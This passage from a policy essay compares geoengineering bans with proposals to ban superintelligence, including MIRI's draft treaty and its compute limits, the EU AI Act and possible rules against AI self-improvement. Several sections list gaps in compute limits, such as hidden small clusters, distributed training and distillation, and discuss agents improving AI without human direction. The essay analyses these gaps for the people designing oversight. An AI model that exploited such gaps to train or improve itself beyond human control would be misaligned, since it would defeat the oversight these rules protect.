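In 2025 Representative Fritts, who had sponsored the ban in the Tennessee House, proposed another bill to define "a pathway to prosecution", according to Fritts4TN's *The Struggle Against Weather Modifcation and Geoengineering in Tennessee* (2025). The bill would have made violations a more serious misdemeanour and extended the offence to anyone who supplied the chemicals or equipment. The Senate version failed in committee that March (FastDemocracy, 2025).

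### The 2026 session

The Federation of American Scientists counted 70 bills to ban or restrict geoengineering or weather modification, introduced in 29 states in the 2026 session. Only one became law. The University of Houston Law Center counts 133 such bills in 38 states since 2023.

It is unclear which measure the federation counted as the one success. It was probably not a ban like Florida's, since in August 2026 the federation still named only Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida as states with bans. It may have been a New Hampshire resolution opposing geoengineering, which the state's House passed in March. Citizens Count's bill tracker entry *HR 35 (2026)* (2026) lists the resolution as having become law, but a resolution of one chamber expresses an opinion and creates no offence. Citizens Count's *HB 1618 (2026)* (2026) shows that the same House had killed a proposed ban a month earlier.

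Some 2026 bills copied Florida. Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2439* (2026), for example, included monthly reports from airports. Others were meant to be more precise about what they banned. Wyoming Legislature's *HB0012* (2026) exempted authorised cloud seeding, snowmaking and firefighting. South Dakota Legislature's *House Bill 1294* (2026) covered only large-scale interventions meant to counteract climate change, which would have left out ordinary cloud seeding. But it counted removing carbon dioxide from the air as geoengineering, so a company doing this with machines on a large enough scale would have committed a felony.

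On 20 October 2026 Alaska's Kenai Peninsula Borough, which has just under 60,000 people, chose permits over a ban. That summer the company Rainmaker had tested cloud seeding near the town of Homer, which surprised and annoyed residents and local officials. The borough passed an ordinance requiring anyone who wants to modify the weather or climate there to disclose their plans and obtain permission, or face a fine. *Climate Permitting Works* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes this as something no government in the world had done before. That may be true for climate interventions, but Florida and Louisiana had both licensed weather modification until they banned it in 2025. The borough also passed a resolution urging Alaska's legislature to act, which left open whether the state should ban unauthorised projects or regulate them through permits.

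## Proposals to ban AI capabilities that do not yet exist

Some scientists, campaigners and politicians want governments to ban superintelligence before any company can build it. Like the environmental bans, their proposals address a technology that does not yet exist, but most of the proposals would ban development as well as use. The closest enacted law, the European Union's AI Act, bans particular uses of AI regardless of how capable the system is.

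### The 2025 statement

The best-known call for such a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should not be lifted until scientists broadly agree that developers will build the technology "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the project.

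Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described this as a ban until the technology can be deployed safely. The sentence is stricter because it covers development. A company could not build a superintelligence and keep it in the laboratory while looking for ways to control it.

The institute defines superintelligence in two ways. The page with the statement describes AI that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In its press release, the threshold is only "most" cognitive tasks, so an AI that beat every human at three-quarters of them would meet only the press release's definition. The difference matters little in a petition, but legislators writing a ban would have to choose one definition.

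The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the proposal, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). His description fits the first condition fairly well, since governments also keep new medicines off the market until their makers show that they are safe. It does not fit the second, because the public could reject a superintelligence that every scientist thought safe. The two conditions still make the prohibition a moratorium. Like paragraph 8(w), the text does not specify who would decide whether the conditions had been met.

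The list of signatories is unusually broad. It includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and five Nobel laureates. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; evangelical leaders; and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch. The statement's own page later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

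The institute published an American opinion poll at the same time, in which 64 per cent said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current lack of regulation. The poll does not support the conclusion of Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Some of the other 95 per cent may want ordinary regulation, and some presumably had no opinion. The 64 per cent figure is better evidence of support for the statement, though it comes from an organisation campaigning for the ban.

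### Bills in Congress and Parliament

By September 2026, bills to ban superintelligent AI had reached legislatures in the United States and Britain, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban together with a new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

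Sanders and Casar want more than the 2025 signatories asked for. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that their ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The bill would also pause work on advanced AI and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Sanders wanted candidates to discuss the issue in that autumn's election campaign, and told Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, that they had "got to start talking about it now".

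The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill would reach technology people already use. It argued that the sponsors themselves describe current AI as having traits the bill would ban. If so, the bill is only partly preemptive. Its sponsors may not mind, since they also want to pause advanced AI, but a company would need to know which of its existing products could put its staff at risk of prison.

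### The British proposal of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on the core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He had spoken to the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and concluded that AI might be approaching a point where it could improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways nobody could fully understand or be sure of controlling.

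The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for an international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

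Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis.

None of the guardrails forbids a capability. A government could accept all four and let its companies build a superintelligence, as long as people could still control it. The first guardrail might still amount to a ban if states took it literally, because nobody knows how to guarantee control of such a system. The AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

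While that proof is missing, development would stop under the 2025 statement, whereas Burnham asked companies to be transparent and responsible and offered the institute's help in testing their models. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and these may show whether the principle would ever require a company to stop development.

### A draft treaty with numbers in it

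*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes how a ban like the one in the 2025 statement could work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published the draft in November 2025.

They argue that AI developers are not on course to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. They think a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, and that even a 10 per cent chance of this would justify a halt that might last decades. The halt would have to be global. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

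The draft bars states from developing or deploying superintelligence, and from permitting activities that materially advance towards it. It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could test for that, the draft presumes that anyone who trains an AI beyond set limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. These limits largely replace the definition as the test for a violation.

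The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a computer performs during training. Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust its billions of internal numbers using a huge body of data. In post-training, they refine the result, for example to make it better at programming. The draft forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and any post-training run above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 need advance approval and monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives all three limits. The 2026 conference version keeps the limits of 10^24 and 10^22.

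Companies already exceed these limits. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit, beginning with GPT-4. The draft would therefore ban an existing activity to prevent a future capability. People could keep using the models they had. The draft limits post-training separately because anyone can download many of the large models. No government could recall the copies, but it could try to stop people from making them much more capable.

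A developer who wanted to train a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve. The treaty's technical body could then examine the partly trained model and pause the run if its abilities looked worrying.

Governments can enforce such limits only if they know where the computers are. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Within 120 days, each state would have to locate every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, register it and place it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

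Supervision of new chips would begin at the factory. The small number of suppliers makes this more practical. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines that TSMC needs.

Inside the registered facilities, inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the declared work to check the declaration. They could also require slow connections between chips. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so slow connections would hinder training but still allow finished models to run. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

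### What 16 chips can do

The limits on chips reinforce the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, but in practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second is a reasonable estimate. Sixteen chips together would perform 6.4 × 10^15 a second. At that rate, they would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24.

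The MIRI authors assume less precise 8-bit arithmetic and fewer delays, which makes the chips about two and a half times as fast.

| Training computation | Rule above this amount | 16 chips at 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second each | 16 chips at the authors' faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | No post-training | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training at all | 5 years | 2 years |

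The owner of the largest unregistered cluster could therefore run small experiments freely, but would need years to reach the main limit. Few people would tie up half a million dollars of equipment for that long to produce a model weaker than ones they could download.

At the same rate per chip, a large data centre with 100,000 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Occasional visits would be useless at such a site, so the draft requires continuous monitoring.

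The limit on post-training looks weaker. Someone with 16 unregistered chips could download a powerful model and do more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training in ten weeks to six months. That would break the agreement, but the rules on chips would not reveal it. Ten owners with 16 chips each could also reach 10^24 FLOP in six months if they could train one model together over the internet. The draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster, but inspectors would have to discover the connection.

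A lower limit on chips would narrow these gaps but be harder to enforce. The authors think intelligence agencies could find a data centre with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. They call their numbers best guesses. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an alternative version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers. A footnote in the draft says the 16-chip limit is twice the one the book called clearly safe.

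### Who would decide

An Executive Council would run the agreement by consensus, at first with only the United States and China as members. The technical body would handle daily supervision and could change the limits, subject to a veto by either member. In an emergency, its director could change them immediately for 30 days.

The technical body would also define which research is restricted. The draft restricts work on more powerful general training methods, on training spread over many small sites, and on better AI chips. It does not restrict research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis.

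A state that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection. The accused state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, though no state would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. But the council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of itself. ENMOD has the same weakness, since the states most able to break it can veto action in the Security Council. The MIRI proposal also relies partly on American and Chinese intelligence services, and on whistleblowers, to whom the parties would offer asylum.

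*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a 15-member council with no veto. Five of the members are the permanent members of the Security Council, and a simple majority can order an inspection. The proposal keeps the same FLOP limits, but a training run that needs approval may go ahead if the supervising agency does not respond or ask for more time within 30 days. This council would be fairer to other countries and harder to block, but the United States and China would have to accept being outvoted on a matter they regard as central to their security.

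If a state or company kept trying to build superintelligence, the parties could use sanctions, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on its facilities, even if the state was outside the agreement. A party that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and let the others verify that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

### The EU AI Act bans uses

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since February 2025. As adopted, Article 5 bans eight practices. Companies may not use AI to manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm, or to exploit weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty. The article also forbids predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, and "social scoring", which means rating people by their behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated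 settings.

The other four practices involve faces, bodies and emotions. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet, or infer a person's race, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live facial recognition to identify people in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

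The bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act do not depend on how capable the AI is. Software that reads emotions is illegal in an office but may be legal in a shop, subject to other rules. A superintelligence would not breach Article 5 just by existing. The Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a company whose model exceeds it only takes on extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The MIRI draft would forbid training at a tenth of that amount.

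The Act also exempts most research. It does not apply to AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, or to research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, although tests in real-world conditions are not exempt under this second exclusion. A laboratory could therefore develop and study a system whose obvious use would be illegal, much as a party to ENMOD may study how to steer hurricanes. That makes sense for emotion-reading software, which does its harm when an employer uses it. People who fear superintelligence think the danger begins in the laboratory, so they would consider a ban on uses too late.

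### Objections and replies

Critics of a ban can point out that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting computation, which a developer can estimate and an inspector can check. This limit can be enforced without an agreed definition of superintelligence, but it is crude. It would stop a harmless large model unless the technical body granted an exemption, and it might allow a dangerous model that needed less computation. A government that doubts superintelligence is near enough to justify a halt would also have no particular reason to accept the 10^24 limit.

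A halt would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. The proposal accepts this, along with losses to industry and financial markets and the end of America's technical lead, but says that existing models would remain available and that the technical body could exempt medical systems, self-driving cars and similar work. Supporters of the 2025 statement likewise argue that specialised tools can cure diseases without superintelligence. The exemptions would protect the benefits of specialised systems, but not those that only a more capable general system could provide. Much of the dispute is about how large those benefits would be.

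Some countries might not join the agreement, but the authors expect that the United States and China could persuade or pressure nearly all the others to join, partly because only members could buy AI chips. They take as their model the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined that treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same. The world has so far survived those failures, but the authors believe it would not survive one uncontrolled superintelligence, so their agreement has to work better than the treaty has.

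That is why they include military force, which they want members to accept without retaliating. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept a strike on its own data centres without retaliating. The threat would be more credible against weaker states, which are also less likely to build superintelligence first.

MIRI concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this. It suggests that the United States and China start by jointly promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The two governments would then open channels between their officials and warn each other of large training runs, and only after that would they negotiate verified limits.

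The most serious technical problem is that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, by one estimate by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and the owner of 16 chips could train it in under 18 days without telling anyone. To keep the same safety margin, the chip limit would have to fall from 16 to about five after one year and to less than one after three, when inspectors would have to look for single chips.

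This is why the draft restricts research as well as computation. If the restrictions worked, the threefold annual gain would slow or stop, and the limits on computation would stay effective for longer. But a few people with ordinary computers can sometimes find a better training method, and cameras in data centres would not detect it. The authors propose interviewing researchers and tracking where they work, which they think is feasible because only a few thousand people work at the leading edge of the field. They admit that later advances could make the plan less effective, and claim only that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately.

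The drafters wanted a halt before any AI could automate AI research. A year later, Burnham warned that this point might be close. If existing models can do much of the research, an agreement that stops new training but lets those models keep running would also have to control how people use them. The drafters expect that to require more intrusive monitoring than anything in their draft.

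## How each ban draws its line, and what that suggests for AI

Drafters can define a banned activity by its purpose, its effects, the technique used or the amount of some measurable input. Collectively, the environmental bans and the AI proposals use all four, often in combination.

The laws of Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida define the banned acts almost entirely by their purpose, so the same act can be legal or illegal depending on what the person intended. The best evidence of that intent is often in private records.

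ENMOD also requires a hostile purpose, but it adds a threshold for effects. A definition based on effects addresses the harm directly and covers any method of causing it, but someone has to show that the effect happened and what caused it. The 2025 statement on superintelligence also uses this kind of definition, since it describes what a system could do, not how anyone would build it.

The Bonn decision of 2008 and the list in the London Protocol's amendment both name a technique, ocean fertilization. People can usually tell in advance whether a ban on a technique applies to them, but they can escape it by finding another way to achieve the same result.

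Among the bans compared here, only MIRI's draft treaty rests on a measurable input, the computing power that goes into training.

| Ban | What the definition rests on | What it misses | What it covers by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENMOD (1977) | Hostile purpose, plus widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | Peaceful solar geoengineering that ruins a neighbour's harvest | Very little |
| Bonn decision (2008) | One technique, ocean fertilization | Other ways of storing carbon at sea, such as sinking seaweed | Open-ocean experiments that could show whether the method works |
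| Paragraph 8(w) (2010) | Deliberate, large-scale effects on sunlight or stored carbon | Small commercial releases, and perhaps the thinning of high clouds | Planting forests over millions of hectares |
| London Protocol amendment (2013, not in force) | Techniques on a list | Every method that members have not listed | Small, harmless projects to feed fish |
| Florida's law (2025) | Purpose alone | Pollution that changes the climate as a side effect | A restaurant's cooling mist |
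| EU AI Act, Article 5 (2024) | Particular uses, many tied to a setting | Dangerous capabilities that nobody uses in a listed way | An emotion-reading tool that a company's own staff want |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | What the system can do | A dangerous system that is still worse than people at some tasks | A safe superintelligence, until scientists and the public accept it |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) | Computing power used in training | A dangerous model that needs less computing power | A harmless large model, unless it gets an exemption |

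ENMOD unintentionally bans very little because a violation has to meet several tests at once, which also makes violations very hard to prove. Florida's single test leaves fewer gaps but unintentionally bans far more.

### Why drafters leave words open

Vague wording helps states agree, as it did with the CBD's "small scale" studies. It also covers methods that nobody has invented yet. A weapon invented in 2030 could fall under ENMOD without an amendment, while a new way of storing carbon at sea would have to be listed under the London Protocol's amendment to be covered.

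Open wording also postpones disputes. The CBD's members adopted their definition of geoengineering in 2010 as a stopgap, listed four definitions two years later, and have still not chosen one. The delay was easier to justify at first than it is now, because nobody knew in 2010 which methods companies would pursue, and a precise text might have covered the wrong ones.

Legal scholars distinguish rules, which are precise (a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour), from standards, which are open (a duty to drive at a reasonable speed). *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow, treats the choice between them largely as a question of when to work out what the law requires. Legislators who write a rule do that work in advance. If they write a standard, a court does it afterwards, and until then people have to guess. Rules therefore take more work to write but less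 to apply, so they are most worthwhile when the same situation comes up often.

On this reasoning, ENMOD's open wording was sensible, because environmental warfare is rare and no two cases are alike. AI companies, however, train models all the time, which favours a rule. The AI thresholds that governments have adopted are very simple rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes such a threshold as comparing a quantity, such as training computation, with a set value and applying more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it.

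A standard also needs somebody to apply it. Courts hear thousands of driving cases, and their decisions gradually give "reasonable speed" a meaning that drivers can rely on. Nobody has done this for the environmental bans. ENMOD's parties have never made a formal complaint, and their one important clarification, on herbicides, came 16 years after they settled the text. The CBD's members have never said which experiments are "small scale". An AI ban in similarly general terms would probably stay as vague unless a court or agency had the power to interpret it and a steady supply of cases.

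Vague wording tends to restrain careful people more than bold ones until someone interprets it. The German government suspended LOHAFEX while ministries argued over the Bonn decision. The company that spread iron off Haida Gwaii three years later asked no government for approval.

Precise wording, by contrast, lets people arrange their work to stay just outside the ban. A developer could train a model with slightly less computation than the limit, or divide the work among several companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists ways around compute thresholds, including distributed training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one).

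### One rule, four wordings

Take a rule that many people worried about superintelligence would support: no AI that improves itself without human direction. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the AI company uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Drafters could turn the rule into law in at least four ways:

- **Purpose:** Nobody may run an AI system in order to have it develop more capable AI without human direction.
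- **Effect:** Nobody may let AI systems make AI substantially more capable without human direction.
- **Technique:** Nobody may let an AI system change its own weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), or the code or data for training itself or a successor, unless a person approves the change.
- **Input:** Nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model unless an outside inspector approves the run.

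The first of three example systems is an agent that writes most of a laboratory's code, which engineers review before use. The second is a small model that someone has downloaded and set to write its own practice problems, mark its own answers and train on the best answers. This takes 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 chip could perform in about a month. The third is a group of several thousand agents that divide up a research project on training methods. They design experiments, run them and pass on the results, while a few people read weekly summaries.

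| Wording | Coding agent under review | Small model that trains itself | Thousands of research agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Allowed | Banned | Depends on what the company wanted |
| Effect | Allowed, if review counts as direction | Probably allowed, because the model is still weak | Banned, but only once AI has improved |
| Technique | Allowed | Banned | Banned only if they change weights, training code or data |
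| Input | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed until somebody starts a large training run |

A legislator would probably want to stop the thousands of agents, allow the coding agent and leave the hobbyist alone, but none of the four wordings reliably does all three.

A ban based on purpose would most clearly apply to the hobbyist, who openly wanted the model to improve itself. The company with thousands of agents could say, perhaps truthfully, that it only wanted to make training cheaper. An inspector would have to find out what its managers intended, just as ENMOD's parties would have to determine the intent of a state that said it was spraying the stratosphere to keep its people cool.

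The effect version seems to fit the danger best, but it requires working out what caused an improvement. Suppose the company's next model is much better than the last one. The agents revised the training method, but the company also doubled its computing power and its staff collected new data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually cannot observe progress in algorithms directly, so they estimate it as the improvement left over after accounting for increases in computation. That leftover would not show how much of the progress came from the agents and how much from people. The Americans had a similar problem in Laos, where they could not distinguish the rain they had caused from the monsoon.

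The technique version depends on what counts as approval. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, says that software agents at Anthropic made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and that the company screened every action before it went ahead and blocked about one in 47,000. One person spending a second on each of a billion decisions would need about 32 years without a break, so people can have checked only a small share. If a person's approval of the screening software counts as approval of each change, the rule permits nearly everything. If it doesn't, a busy laboratory would have to stop using agents for most of this work. The agents could also become better at research without any change to their weights, by writing improved instructions for one another or by running for longer.

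The input version has a gap because computing power is also used for inference, which means running a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing training thresholds and finds that none creates any duty about inference. Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI and helped draft its treaty, points out in *The Closing Window* that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on just a few. Barnett also warns that models able to automate AI research could make rapid progress through inference alone.

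Drafters could count inference towards the limit. That would cover the research agents, but also a chat service with millions of users, whose inference uses an enormous amount of computation without improving any AI system.

Still, a limit on training might restrain the research agents indirectly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training computation to make use of them. In that case, if computation stopped growing, capability would level off however many improvements the agents found. But the paper also suggests that an AI with a fixed amount of computing power might find ways to get more from small training runs, which a training limit does not restrict.

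Combining two of the wordings would probably work better than using any one alone. An inspector could examine projects that exceed a limit on computation, including inference for AI research, and those projects could go ahead only if they passed a looser test of human direction, which somebody would still have to apply. *Beyond Training* accepts a similar role for compute thresholds, to pick out models that may need attention, but not to govern them after training.

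### A capability that arrives by degrees

All four wordings assume that a capability is either present or absent, but Anthropic's figures suggest that self-improvement may not arrive all at once. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Reuters gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March. Humans and AI worked together on more than 90 per cent of the research, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work the company measured.

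Under a rule against fully autonomous self-improvement, Anthropic would therefore have had nothing to report in either February or August. If the rule had instead barred AI from leading more than a fifth of a laboratory's research, Anthropic would have gone from well below the limit to above it in about six months. For comparison, ENMOD took two years and eight months from the first Soviet draft to the signing ceremony.

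A percentage like this would also be hard to use in law. Anthropic measured it with ratings from its own models, on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a standard list of the tasks that make up AI research, named after the US government's database of occupations, but acknowledges that even a perfect list would not show how well AI performs each task. A company near a legal limit could divide its work into tasks differently, or formally put a person in charge of a project that the AI mostly ran.

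The legislators struggle to decide when to intervene because no step from 1 per cent to 26 per cent looks like the right moment. A numerical limit, even an arbitrary one, would at least fix that moment in advance.

### Counting before the act

The main advantage that an AI ban could have over the environmental ones is that inspectors could enforce it before anyone does the banned thing. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips. An inspector can compare that figure with a limit and refuse permission. By contrast, a government usually learns about an effect on the weather only after somebody has acted. A failed monsoon might show that a neighbour's spraying was dangerous, but by then the harvest is gone, and scientists may argue for years about the cause.

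*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the jurisdictions it compares rely on companies to report how much computation they use, and have no independent technical way to check those reports. The inspections in MIRI's draft are meant to fill this gap.

An accurate figure for training computation is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than the earlier GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 did better on a range of tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A computation limit set between the two would have allowed GPT-5 despite its better results, while banning GPT-4.5.

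Geoengineering also has measurable inputs, and the CBD's members could have set limits in tonnes of iron or sulphur dioxide. These would have worked better than limits on computation in one respect, because the same amount of computation produces a more capable model every year. A tonne of sulphur dioxide released in the same way will cool the planet about as much in 2036 as it does today, although scientists don't know exactly how much that is. New particles might reflect more sunlight per tonne, but the limits could name each material separately.

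### How fast a compute limit ages

The estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year is based on data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training. Newer estimates vary widely, and several are much higher.

MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each of several levels of ability, it tracks the least computation any model had used to reach that level and measures how fast that amount fell. The median rate was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60. The forecast for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method, which it calls "quite unreliable", and found rates from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10.

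How long a ban's limits last depends on which rate is right. At the threefold rate, a model at the upper limit in MIRI's draft would fall below the monitoring limit in a little over four years. At the tenfold rate it would take two years, and at the 60-fold rate less than 14 months. The numbers are too uncertain to choose between these rates, but even the tenfold rate would make a limit obsolete sooner than most treaties enter into force.

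A ban on large training runs might slow this process. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the largest gains in efficiency depend on scale. Frontier companies gained by a factor of tens of thousands, while developers of small models gained far less, so limits on computation could substantially slow progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) seems to conflict with this finding. It lists past innovations, assesses how many researchers could still have discovered under various caps on computation, and concludes that caps alone would probably not slow progress dramatically.

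The two findings can both be true, because one concerns how much a technique helps and the other how much computation is needed to discover it. Researchers under a ban might keep finding techniques through small experiments but be unable to use them fully. If the ban ended or failed, developers could then apply several years of discoveries at once. Barnett thinks governments that want to hold back AI for more than a few months would probably need to restrict some research as well.

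### Raising and lowering the number

The alternative is to keep changing the limit, but proposals differ even on the initial one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that a panel of experts should meet regularly to revise such limits, and that regulators should be able to act quickly on its advice. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP without a new law, but having this power evidently does not guarantee that it will be used. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected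 tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

The European threshold and a ban would also need to move in opposite directions. The AI Act's threshold is meant to pick out the most advanced models. As companies use more computation, a fixed threshold covers too many models, which creates pressure to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. It finds that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's computation would cover a roughly steady number of models, about 15 a year. That would suit a regulator with a limited staff, but it would be useless as a ban because the limit would rise with each new largest model.

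To keep preventing the same danger, a ban's limit has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Under MIRI's draft, the United States or China could veto each cut. Drafters could avoid this by writing the cuts into the treaty, for example by dividing the limit by ten every year unless the members agreed to stop. The need for consensus would then keep the limit falling, much as it has kept paragraph 8(w) in place. But if efficiency improved only threefold a year, the schedule would soon ban a lot of harmless work, and a single state could block a correction.

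No schedule could keep lowering the limit forever, because smaller computing sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a site of that size would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three days. Enforcing even the starting limit in MIRI's draft therefore depends on sales records, informants and other ways of finding hidden chips. As the limit falls, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, while the monitoring of known sites and the tracking of new chips keep working.

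## Research exceptions and conditions for lifting a ban

Drafters of a ban have to decide whether to exempt scientific research and who judges whether a project qualifies. The bans and proposals described so far handle these decisions in six ways.

| Design | Example | Who decides what counts as research | Duty to inform other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research left free | ENMOD (1977) | Nobody needs to, because the treaty bans only hostile use | None for any particular project |
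| Exception by place | Bonn decision (2008) | Each government | None |
| Exception by scale and setting | Paragraph 8(w) (2010) | Each government | None, though members later invited reports |
| Case-by-case assessment | London framework (2010) | The government that receives the proposal | It should consult countries the project might affect |
| No exception | Florida's law (2025) | A court, if a prosecutor brings a case | None |
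| Sorting by an international body | MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | The treaty's technical body | Yes, through that body |

ENMOD leaves scientific research free. This is the simplest approach for scientists, but it allows a state to develop a method to the point of use without warning its neighbours. The EU AI Act treats scientific research in much the same way.

A research exception based on location should be the easiest kind to check, although the Bonn decision never defined "coastal waters". Limiting research to coastal waters also keeps scientists out of the open ocean, where most of the iron-poor water is.

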